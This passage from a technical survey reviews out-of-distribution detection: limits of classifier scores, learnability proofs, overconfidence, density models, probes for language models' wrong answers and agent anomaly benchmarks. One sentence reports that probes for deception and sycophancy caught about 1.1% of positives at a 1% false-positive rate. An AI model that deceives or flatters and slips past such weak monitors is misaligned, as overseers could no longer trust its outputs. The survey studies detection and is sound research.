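Retraining shows how much a detector's results vary on the shifts researchers tested, but not how the detector will perform on untested ones. Mathematical results and experiments designed to make a detector fail provide some information about those untested shifts.

### Scores that measure something else

Li and colleagues make the most general case against detectors built on ordinary classifiers. Their argument has four steps:

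1. A classifier trained only on known classes learns features that separate those classes and has no reason to learn others.
2. A feature-based score therefore measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to choose.
3. Neither quantity settles whether the input came from another distribution. An OOD input can have ordinary features and a clear label, and an ID input can have an ambiguous one.
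4. Such cases are common, and the usual remedies do not remove them.

They conclude that the whole approach is misspecified. To illustrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as OOD inputs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy. But it wasn't trained to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. In a second example, a small network trained on cars and trucks was as confident about dogs as about trucks.

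Errors on ID images come from ambiguity. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier's uncertainty about them is justified. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as ID data, logit-based scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

They also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID examples, detectors using logit-based scores accepted 95% to 96% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, which is no better than chance. They accepted 83% to 88% of the pairs in QNLI, which comes from a question-answering task. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the classifier may handle this covariate shift well. The SNLI result is a failure only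 if the detector is meant to flag text from a new source.

These examples show that the mismatch exists, but a score can measure the wrong quantity and still be useful. A detector that can't distinguish one OOD input in five from in-distribution inputs, but ranks the rest perfectly, still gets an AUROC of 90%. The AUROCs above 90% on many far-OOD benchmarks are therefore compatible with the argument. The argument does rule out a guarantee of good ranking, because the ranking depends on how the new inputs relate to the training classes, which nobody can check before the inputs arrive.

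### How much the features reveal

Li and colleagues estimated how well any feature-based score could do by training a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, using labels a real detector never has, and testing it on held-out images of both kinds. The features came from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, and the OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from the ID images, and they call the remaining error irreducible.

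The linear classifier's error estimates what the features lack, but it isn't a lower limit on the error of every detector, because a curved boundary might succeed where a linear one fails. Suppose the ID features fill a disc and the OOD features form a ring around it. A linear classifier gets an AUROC of about 50%, while a detector that scores each point by its distance from the centre gets 100%. The experiment also used only the last layer's features, and earlier layers may hold more information, as they did in the medical tests of OpenMIBOOD.

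A second experiment does not depend on this assumption. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the combined ID and OOD features, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, so the full distance included many directions that only added noise. But the useful directions differed between OOD sets. For one transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

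The strongest part of the case is that the features often contain the information needed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but someone with only in-distribution (ID) data can't know which feature directions to use. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM try to infer those directions from ID data. On the transformers tested with ImageNet-OOD, they barely improved on plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

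### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and related Bayesian methods can't solve this problem either. These methods treat disagreement between plausible models as a sign that an input is OOD. With unlimited ID data, they argue, only one model would remain plausible, so the disagreement would vanish even though OOD inputs would still exist. In their experiment, they put a probability distribution over the weights of a single linear layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, until it was close to a single model's.

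The experiment didn't include an ensemble of separately trained networks, and the argument applies only partly to such an ensemble. ID data can determine the weights of one linear layer on fixed features. In a whole network, some weights may affect only unfamiliar inputs, so separately trained networks can keep giving different predictions for those inputs. Averaging several networks improved detection in the ImageNet retraining experiments.

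The evidence on outlier exposure is more direct. Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without outliers, using three seeds. Training with outliers improved detection on most sets of new classes but not on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outlier photographs. It also lowered accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by over 10%. Users whose classifier must handle new cameras or poor lighting may therefore not want to train with outliers.

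Adding an "other" class had a similar limit. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger models help more than the general argument might suggest. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50 and 56% with ViT-G/14, a very large transformer pretrained with DINOv2. On the large model's features, the linear classifier was still more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse. Some gains from pretraining occur because the model was pretrained on the collection that supplied the test images, as when AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

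### What an algorithm can learn from ID data alone

Examples can show that particular detectors fail, but not that every possible detector must. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, address the general question, extending their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They consider an algorithm that sees n ID examples and then chooses a score from a fixed set, such as all the scores that one network architecture can compute. A *case* pairs an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies, in every allowed case,

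average of (best AUROC in the set − AUROC of the chosen score) ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for all cases. The standard is relative, so a problem can be learnable even if the best AUROC is low.

Without assumptions about the OOD data, detection is not learnable. Suppose the only possible inputs are a and b, and ID data contain them equally often. In one case every OOD input is a, and in the other every OOD input is b. A score that ranks a as more likely OOD gets an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second, and the opposite score does the reverse. The ID data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm cannot use them to determine which score to choose, no matter how much ID data it has. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any set of scores that contains two ranking some pair of inputs in opposite orders, and every useful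 set contains two such scores.

The ID and OOD inputs overlap in this example, but detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose all ID inputs lie at 0 on a line, the OOD inputs lie either at +1 or at −1, and the available scores can only rise or only fall along the line. One score is perfect for +1 and another for −1, but none is perfect for both. Adding the score |x| fixes this case, but not the general problem. The proof covers any set of scores with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Standard networks have a finite VC dimension. If the set also contains, for each input, a score that ranks that input as the most OOD, detection fails whenever the input space is large enough.

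Several conditions make detection learnable again:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** A large enough network can then represent every boundary it might need. Digital images technically qualify, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so this is little help in practice.
- **Spread-out data.** If the combined ID and OOD data are neither too dense nor too sparse anywhere in a bounded space, the OOD inputs can't all crowd into a small region where the detector is wrong. Some available score must also be perfect in each case.
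- **One score that suits every case.** When there are finitely many ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can be nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. This result concerns classification error, and Fang, Li and colleagues have no equivalent for AUROC.
- **A gap between ID and OOD inputs.** If every OOD input is more than a distance τ from all possible ID inputs, a nearest-neighbour detector works with enough data. Eventually almost every ID input has a training example within τ, while no OOD input does. The result also requires a bounded, closed input space and ID classes that are themselves learnable.

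The gap condition suits far-OOD data, but near-OOD data may overlap with ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues say that a theory of when near-OOD detection is feasible is an open question. Even for far-OOD data, the gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distance. For example, the three-class network gave dogs and cats nearly the same features, even though they look different in photographs.

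Fang, Li and colleagues also describe their results as theoretical support for MSP, ODIN and energy, but the support is limited. They prove that, under certain conditions, some algorithm can find a good detector among those that use one of these scores, but not that ordinary classifier training finds one.

The impossibility results also use a demanding standard of learnability, in which a single ε(n) has to hold for all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this *uniform* learnability from a weaker, non-uniform version, and show that several negative results become positive under the weaker one. In non-uniform learning, the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, so a user may not know in advance how much is enough. No amount of data would settle the example with inputs a and b, even under the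 weaker standard.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers of a very common type, ReLU networks, can become highly confident about inputs far from anything they have seen. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

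The proof follows an input x as a factor α scales it up. The points αx lie on a straight ray, which can cross only finitely many regions, so beyond some α the ray stays in one of them. There the logits are

z_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. Unless two classes tie for the largest v_k · x, the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to α, and the MSP approaches 1. With logits of 0.3α and 0.1α + 1, for example, the gap is 0.2α − 1. The MSP is 50% at α = 5, 73% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 50.

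A softmax temperature only divides the gap by a constant, so it delays the effect without preventing it. The energy score also fails if the top logit rises along the ray. Feature distances are less vulnerable to this failure. Far out on the ray the features are also linear in α, so if they change at all, they end up far from the training features.

Hein and colleagues checked the result by multiplying random noise images until each network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Even after Hein and colleagues brought the scaled noise back into the valid range, the networks had a confidence above 95% on at least 98.7% of the images.

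Scaling up an input strengthens the network's internal signals, while the shifts under which Kang and colleagues observed a drift towards a constant guess tended to weaken them, so the two results need not conflict. An input's distance from the training data doesn't by itself determine the network's confidence.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby variants with the highest confidence they could find. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, this raised MSP's AUROC from 3.5% to 99.9% on such worst-case noise and from 85.0% to 98.1% on the house numbers in SVHN, with no loss of accuracy. It didn't help with the new classes of everyday objects in CIFAR-100, where AUROC went from 85.6% to 85.2%. Larger scaling factors also still produced high confidence, so the training didn't remove the effect in the theorem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence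 on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) removes it by adding an extra class to the architecture and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data.

### Why density models are no simple escape

One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs, p(x), without labels, and flag inputs with a low p(x). In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method can fail completely. Image models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

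Generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 images. "Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" explains this partly by SVHN's pixel values, which have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but vary less. For a simple example, suppose an ID image consists of 3,072 independent normally distributed values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model matches this distribution exactly. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of an image is minus half the sum of its squared values. It averages −1,536 for ID images, with a standard deviation of 39. OOD images whose values have mean 0 and variance 0.5 average −768, so practically all of them get a higher likelihood than any ID image. Using low likelihood to detect OOD images therefore gives an AUROC close to 0%, even though the model fits the ID distribution perfectly.

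Flaws in the learned model can also cause OOD detection to fail. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) studied normalizing flows, a type of generative model, and found that they tend to learn correlations between neighbouring pixels instead of what the picture shows. Many kinds of image share those correlations. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that very small errors in the estimated density can cause failures even when ID and OOD images don't overlap.

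One proposed remedy is to flag images whose likelihood is unusually high or low, or more generally to test whether an image is *typical*. In the simple model, the sum of squares is almost always near 3,072 for ID images and near 1,536 for OOD ones, so a test of that sum separates them perfectly. But Li and colleagues point out that someone has to choose which statistic to test. For example, an image of all zeros has a highly atypical sum of squares even though its average value is perfectly typical.

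They also object to using p(x) itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In their example, ID data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct ID model flags values far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 85.5%. A model that wrongly places the mean far below 0 flags only larger values and gets 92.1%.

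This proves that a better density model can be a worse detector, but the absurd model scores higher only because the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, the absurd model's AUROC would be 7.9%, while the correct model's would still be 85.5%. The correct model is therefore the safer choice when it isn't known where OOD inputs will appear.

Their experiments on real images are harder to dismiss. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, as in Mahalanobis distance, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one with equal variance in every direction. The model fitted held-out ID data less and less well, while its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. This score did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, and the model could often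 reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. The choice of score seems to matter, since DUO also uses a diffusion model and did well on average on other datasets.

### The Invisible Gorilla effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case where OOD inputs become easier to detect as they come to resemble the training data, the reverse of what researchers usually assume. The name refers to a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

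In the clearest test, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, where the heart appears as a bright area. They then added small squares of varying brightness to the test images, covering 1% of each. Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3 AUROC points. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the method detected dark squares better, by 4.3 points. Each result is an average over 25 runs. The reversal is good evidence that the appearance of the region the classifier relies on affects what the detector finds.

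The larger study covered 40 detectors and real marks on photographs of skin lesions. The classifiers were trained on unmarked images, and the OOD images contained ink or colour charts. Anthony and colleagues compared marks close in colour to the lesions, such as red, with marks in other colours. Feature-based scores lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC on the dissimilar colours, and logit-based scores lost 1.5. The nearest-neighbour score fell from 85.7% on red ink to 70.1% on ink of other colours. The missed colours also reduced the classifier's accuracy most, by about 20 points for purple ink.

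The size of the effect for ink is uncertain, because only 22 images have red ink alone. An AUROC of 85.7% on so few images has a standard error of about 5 points by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The 25 training runs don't reduce this error, because they all use the same red-ink images. Anthony and colleagues also chose the best settings, including the network layer, separately for each type of mark. With hundreds of settings and only 22 images, that choice probably favours red ink. In some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

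The colour charts provide more images and show a smaller effect of colour, a few points rather than fifteen. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.7% on charts similar in colour to the lesions and 95.4% on the others. When Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the similar charts black, AUROC fell to 93.8%. When they recoloured the others to match a lesion, it rose to 96.1%.

Anthony and colleagues explain the effect by how the features vary. Differences in the marks' colour tended to lie along directions in which the training features already vary a lot (rank correlation 0.47). Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in those directions, so a very different colour may hardly raise the score. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several feature-based scores, though not for all. Anthony and colleagues found those directions with OOD images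 of colour charts, then tested the effect of removing them on ink. The method carried over from one kind of mark to another, but it still required OOD images that varied in the relevant attribute, in this case colour.

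## Detectors for language models and agents on held-out domains

Papers on language models use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two different tests. Suppose a developer uses trivia questions to train a detector of a language model's wrong answers, and users then ask the model about medicine. An OOD detection test checks whether a detector can tell the medical questions from the trivia. A transfer test checks whether the detector of wrong answers can still tell wrong medical answers from right ones. In the transfer test, every input is OOD and the wrong answers are the positive class, so a high "OOD AUROC" doesn't show that any detector can tell medical questions from trivia.

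Many detectors of wrong answers are *probes*, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. The simplest probes compute a weighted sum of the activations, while others are networks with a few layers.

OOD detection is harder to define for a large language model than for an image classifier. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on very broad web text blurs the line between in-distribution and OOD data. Researchers can avoid this problem by treating a narrower dataset as in-distribution, such as the one used to fine-tune the model.

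### New topics and new classes in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared two scores on text. One was the MSP of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned as a classifier. The other was the perplexity of GPT-2, an early text generator, fine-tuned on the same ID data. For a text of T words or word pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

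It is high when the text is hard to predict. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic ones, which depend on the label, and background ones, such as genre, which don't. If the two are independent, the background cancels out of the ideal classifier's probabilities:

p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic features | y) · p(y)

MSP should therefore miss a change of background, while perplexity responds to both kinds of feature. The table gives some of their AUROCs, in percent.

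| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, five classes | News, other classes | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Wikipedia, four classes | Wikipedia, other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Pairs from other genres (MNLI) | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| MNLI | MNLI with a repeated phrase added | 19.6 | 51.6 |

MSP did better than perplexity on both tests with new classes. Perplexity did better on 11 of 12 pairs with a new topic or source, though those pairs come from only six datasets. MSP's 57.5% on business reviews may not be a fault, because the classifier was slightly more accurate there than on film reviews, and acting on the alarms would mostly have meant discarding correct answers.

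The last row shows a weakness of perplexity. Adding "and true is true" five times makes a text odd to a human reader but easier for GPT-2 to predict, so the altered texts usually had lower perplexity than the originals. Image models that assign a high likelihood to images of house numbers fail in a similar way.

### Summaries of unfamiliar articles

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tests OOD detection on PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on BBC news articles that is much smaller than current chat models. An existing detector averages the model's internal vectors over all the words of an article and uses that average to compute a Mahalanobis distance.

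The average can hide what is unusual. Suppose an ID text has two words with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an OOD text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0). AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one,

z̄ = Σ_t a_t z_t, with a_t proportional to exp(β · w · z_t)

where z_t is the vector of word t, β sets how uneven the weights are, and training chooses the direction w. If w is (1, 1) and β is large, the ID text's average moves to about (1, 1), while the OOD text's stays at (0, 0). The detector uses several such directions and adds up the squared differences from the corresponding averages over the training texts.

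On news from CNN and the Daily Mail, this raised AUROC from 69.0% to 97.5%. When 95% of BBC articles were accepted as ID, the share of CNN and Daily Mail articles also accepted fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. The older detector already had AUROCs above 98% on Reddit posts and chat messages, so most of the gain was on news from other publishers. The gain on English-French translation was much smaller. The average share accepted there fell from 77.1% for the best earlier method to 70.4%.

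The standard deviation of AP-OOD's AUROC on the CNN and Daily Mail articles was 0.3 points across five data splits and training runs. Those runs probably retrained only the detector, so the variation could be larger if PEGASUS were retrained too. When Szyc and colleagues fine-tuned BERT itself with new seeds, MSP's AUROC had a range of 36 points.

### Probes for wrong answers

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, ran a large transfer test called ProbeDrift. They trained over 2,000 probes to predict how good a language model's answers are, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The test data stayed the same while the 1,800 training examples came from one of five sources:

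- the same dataset as the test examples;
- nine other datasets, some with the same task and some with a different one (the "left-out dataset" setting);
- one other dataset with the same task;
- several datasets with a different task, such as summarisation when the test is question answering;
- one dataset with a different task.

Their metric is the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). They reject the answers with the highest predicted uncertainty first and plot the average quality of the remaining answers. With A for the area under this curve,

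PRR = (A_probe − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

PRR is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one that is worse than random. Unlike AUROC, it can use graded quality scores instead of right-or-wrong labels. These scores came mostly from AlignScore, a model that rates how well an answer agrees with a reference text.

The table gives PRR for Llama, averaged over three datasets with short answers. The last row is the probability that the model assigns to its whole answer. Papers also abbreviate this score as MSP, for maximum sequence probability, but it is not the softmax baseline.

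| Method | Same dataset | Left-out dataset | One dataset, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Last-layer probe (SAPLMA) | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Attention probe (Uhead, two layers) | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| Distance combined with sequence probability (HUQ-SATMD) | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
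| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The middle-layer probe loses over a quarter of its PRR on a left-out dataset and almost half when the training data come from several datasets with a different task. The attention probe is just as good on familiar data but does worse than random when the task changes, so a test on familiar data would not have shown this difference between the probes. Sequence probability needs no training examples, so its row is constant. Only one trained method beats it on any shifted test with short answers, by 0.02.

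The columns are not strictly ordered by difficulty, because training on one dataset with the same task often gives worse results than training on a different task. For these short-answer tests, that one dataset was MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, so the subject changed even though the task didn't. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their settings mix changes in task, domain, difficulty, answer length and variety.

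On long answers, the middle-layer probe's PRR fell from 0.32 on the same dataset to 0.03 on a left-out one. Part of this drop depends on the grader. For PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, Stacey and colleagues also used GPT-5 to grade both the training and the test answers. The probe's PRR was then 0.69 on the same dataset. It still fell substantially, to 0.31 in the left-out setting and 0.46 after training on a different task, but the probe remained useful.

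Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset still do well, so the activations retain information about correctness, but how they relate to it changes between datasets. The ImageNet experiments, in which the useful feature directions differed between OOD sets, suggest a similar problem. Tests on familiar data also hide the effects of design choices. Averaging the activations over the whole answer gave a PRR of 0.58 on the same dataset, against 0.57 for the last word piece alone. After training on a different task, the figures were 0.25 and 0.09.

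### Five seeds for ProbeDrift

The main ProbeDrift results use one seed, but Stacey and colleagues repeated some of them with five seeds on Llama. The table gives the mean PRR and standard deviation. The last column gives the original single-seed result for a different task. SciQ is a set of science questions.

| Probe and test data | Same dataset | Left-out dataset | Different task | Different task, one seed |
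|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, SciQ | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Last layer, SciQ | 0.57 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.18 | −0.33 |
| Middle layer, average of three datasets | 0.58 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.30 |

Averaged over three datasets, the middle-layer probe's score drops by 0.36. This is about seven times the standard deviation across seeds under a change of task, so the seed does not explain the drop. But the spread across seeds grows with the size of the shift, so a single run is least reliable on the largest shifts, where the probe is also weakest.

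As with Ray's detector, the average over several datasets appears to vary less than the result on a single dataset. Someone who uses the probe on one kind of question after a change of task should expect a standard deviation closer to 0.10 than to 0.05.

The middle layer's advantage also looked larger with the single seed than it did across several. On SciQ, after training on a different task, the middle layer led the last layer by 0.68 with the original seed but by an average of 0.31 over five seeds. The smaller lead is still more than three standard errors, so the middle layer is probably better. Many of the gaps between other methods in the main table are 0.1 or less, and one seed can't establish how those methods rank.

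### Using an OOD score to decide when to trust a probe

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two tasks. Their *hybrid back-off* method ranks a new input's Mahalanobis distance among those of the training inputs. If R is the share of training inputs that are closer, then approximately

weight on sequence probability = min(R + 0.5, 1)

and the probe gets the rest. An input with R = 0.2 gives the probe a weight of 0.3, and any input beyond the middle of the training data gives it none.

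On short answers with Llama, this method got a PRR of 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 on a left-out one, both better than sequence probability. Under larger shifts it got 0.57, because it had stopped using the probe and fallen back on sequence probability. With Gemma it did slightly worse than sequence probability on the left-out dataset (0.61 against 0.64). The fallback doesn't help on long answers, where sequence probability is no better than chance.

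### A steadier probe on biomedical questions

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, report much less variation between seeds. Their method, QAOD, removes from the answer's activations h_A the part that points in the same direction as the question's activations h_Q:

v = h_A − ((h_A · h_Q) / ‖h_Q‖²) · h_Q

If h_Q is (2, 0) and h_A is (3, 1), v is (0, 1). The idea is that the part removed from h_A, here (3, 0), mostly reflects the subject of the question. QAOD then selects the layers and units that best separate right from wrong answers in training and feeds them to a small network. One version uses only v, and a joint version also uses h_Q.

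Yao and colleagues trained the probes on three general question-answering datasets and tested them on BioASQ, a biomedical one. The table gives AUROC in percent for two sizes of the language model Qwen3, with wrong answers as the class to detect.

| Probe | 14B, one seed | 14B, five seeds | 30B, one seed | 30B, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAOD, v only | 76.7 | 77.7 ± 0.4 | 77.5 | 76.8 ± 0.2 |
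| QAOD, joint | 71.6 | 70.5 ± 2.2 | 74.3 | 73.9 ± 0.8 |
| SAPLMA | 55.3 | 51.4 ± 4.6 | 63.6 | 72.4 ± 4.9 |

The v-only probe is steady in transfer, scoring 78.2%, compared with 80.0% when it is trained on BioASQ itself. The joint probe scores higher when trained on BioASQ, at about 86%, but loses 12 to 15 points in transfer. As in ProbeDrift, a test on familiar data would have favoured the probe that transfers less well.

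The size of QAOD's lead over SAPLMA is much less certain on the larger model than on the smaller one. On the larger model, the lead was 14 points with one seed but 4.4 points over five, about twice its standard error. The single seed, 42, is one of the five. If both tables report the same run, SAPLMA's other four runs averaged about 74.6%, only two points behind QAOD. On the smaller model, the lead was 26 points, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of seed.

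Subtracting the question's direction explains only part of the result. Without that step, a probe given both question and answer scored 69.9% on the smaller model and 76.1% on the larger one. A probe given only the question scored 71.1% and 73.0%. Much of what these probes detect may therefore be how hard a question is for the model, rather than errors in a particular answer.

The two studies conflict less than their seed results suggest. SAPLMA varies widely under shift in both, so the stability is specific to one QAOD probe. The shift to BioASQ also changes the subject but not the task, whereas ProbeDrift's largest standard deviations came from a change of task. Neither study retrained the language model.

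Two other papers from 2026 give reasons for caution about probes. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) improved detection of wrong answers on familiar data but found transfer between very different datasets still difficult. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) added internal activations to a strong detector built from the model's outputs, which raised AUROC by about 0.004 on one task and 0.039 on another.

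A detector with a moderate AUROC can still perform at about chance level when the false positive rate is low. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations. On a held-out role-playing set, one probe had an AUROC of 0.669 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.71), but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 1.1% of the positives, about as many as random flagging would.

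### Agents and the time confound

An agent acts repeatedly, so a detector has to score a sequence of steps. *OOD-RL-Bench* tests this with a small network trained to land a simulated spacecraft, not a language model. Each episode lasts up to 500 steps, and an anomaly begins at step 166. The nine anomalies are:

- in what the agent observes: noise, missing readings, shuffled readings, delayed readings and a sudden shift in all readings;
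- in the spacecraft or its controls: a stuck engine control, exaggerated movement, movement exaggerated only when the main engine fires, and a gradual drift.

Comparing a detector's scores before and after step 166 is a poor test of whether it detects anomalies, because late steps differ from early ones even in a normal episode, as the spacecraft descends and lands. A detector that output only the step number would get an AUROC of 100% without responding to any anomaly.

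The Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, came close to this. It had an AUROC of 0.901 in the obvious test, but it still got 0.812 on normal episodes when the steps from 166 onwards were labelled anomalous although nothing had happened. The benchmark therefore compares each anomalous step with the same step of a normal episode started from the same seed. The step-number detector would get 0.5 in this comparison, and the Lyapunov detector fell to 0.539.

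The table gives the matched results for all eight detectors, averaged over the nine anomalies. It also gives their AUROC on normal episodes with the false labels. The matched classes are equal in size, so a random detector would get an AUPRC of about 0.5.

| Detector | Matched AUROC | Matched AUPRC | AUROC with no anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state (PEDM) | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.675 |
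| Statistics over a window of steps | 0.839 | 0.847 | 0.642 |
| Estimated density of states | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.376 |
| Disagreement between predictors | 0.720 | 0.740 | 0.669 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 0.717 | 0.457 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.675 | 0.661 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.530 | 0.812 |
| Accumulated deviation (CUSUM) | 0.495 | 0.556 | 0.637 |

The confound can also make a good detector look worse than it is. The density score tends to fall late in a normal episode, so comparing late steps with early ones would understate its performance. Matching steps by time corrects both overestimates and underestimates, but it needs normal episodes for comparison, which are easier to get from a simulator than from an agent in use.

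AUROC varied widely between anomalies, which the averages don't show. The best detector for each anomaly had an AUROC of at least 0.997 on noise, missing readings, shuffled readings and the sudden shift, but only 0.697 on delayed readings and 0.636 when movement changed only with the main engine. These results come from one trained agent and 20 episodes per anomaly. The confidence intervals were computed by resampling episodes, so they don't include variation from retraining the agent.

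A detector with a high AUROC could still be slow to raise an alarm. PEDM had the highest matched AUROC but took an average of 272 of the remaining 334 steps to raise one. This average counts episodes without an alarm as 334 steps. Few anomalous steps exceeded PEDM's threshold, which was the highest score on normal validation data. The window statistics had a slightly lower AUROC but raised the alarm after 49 steps on average.
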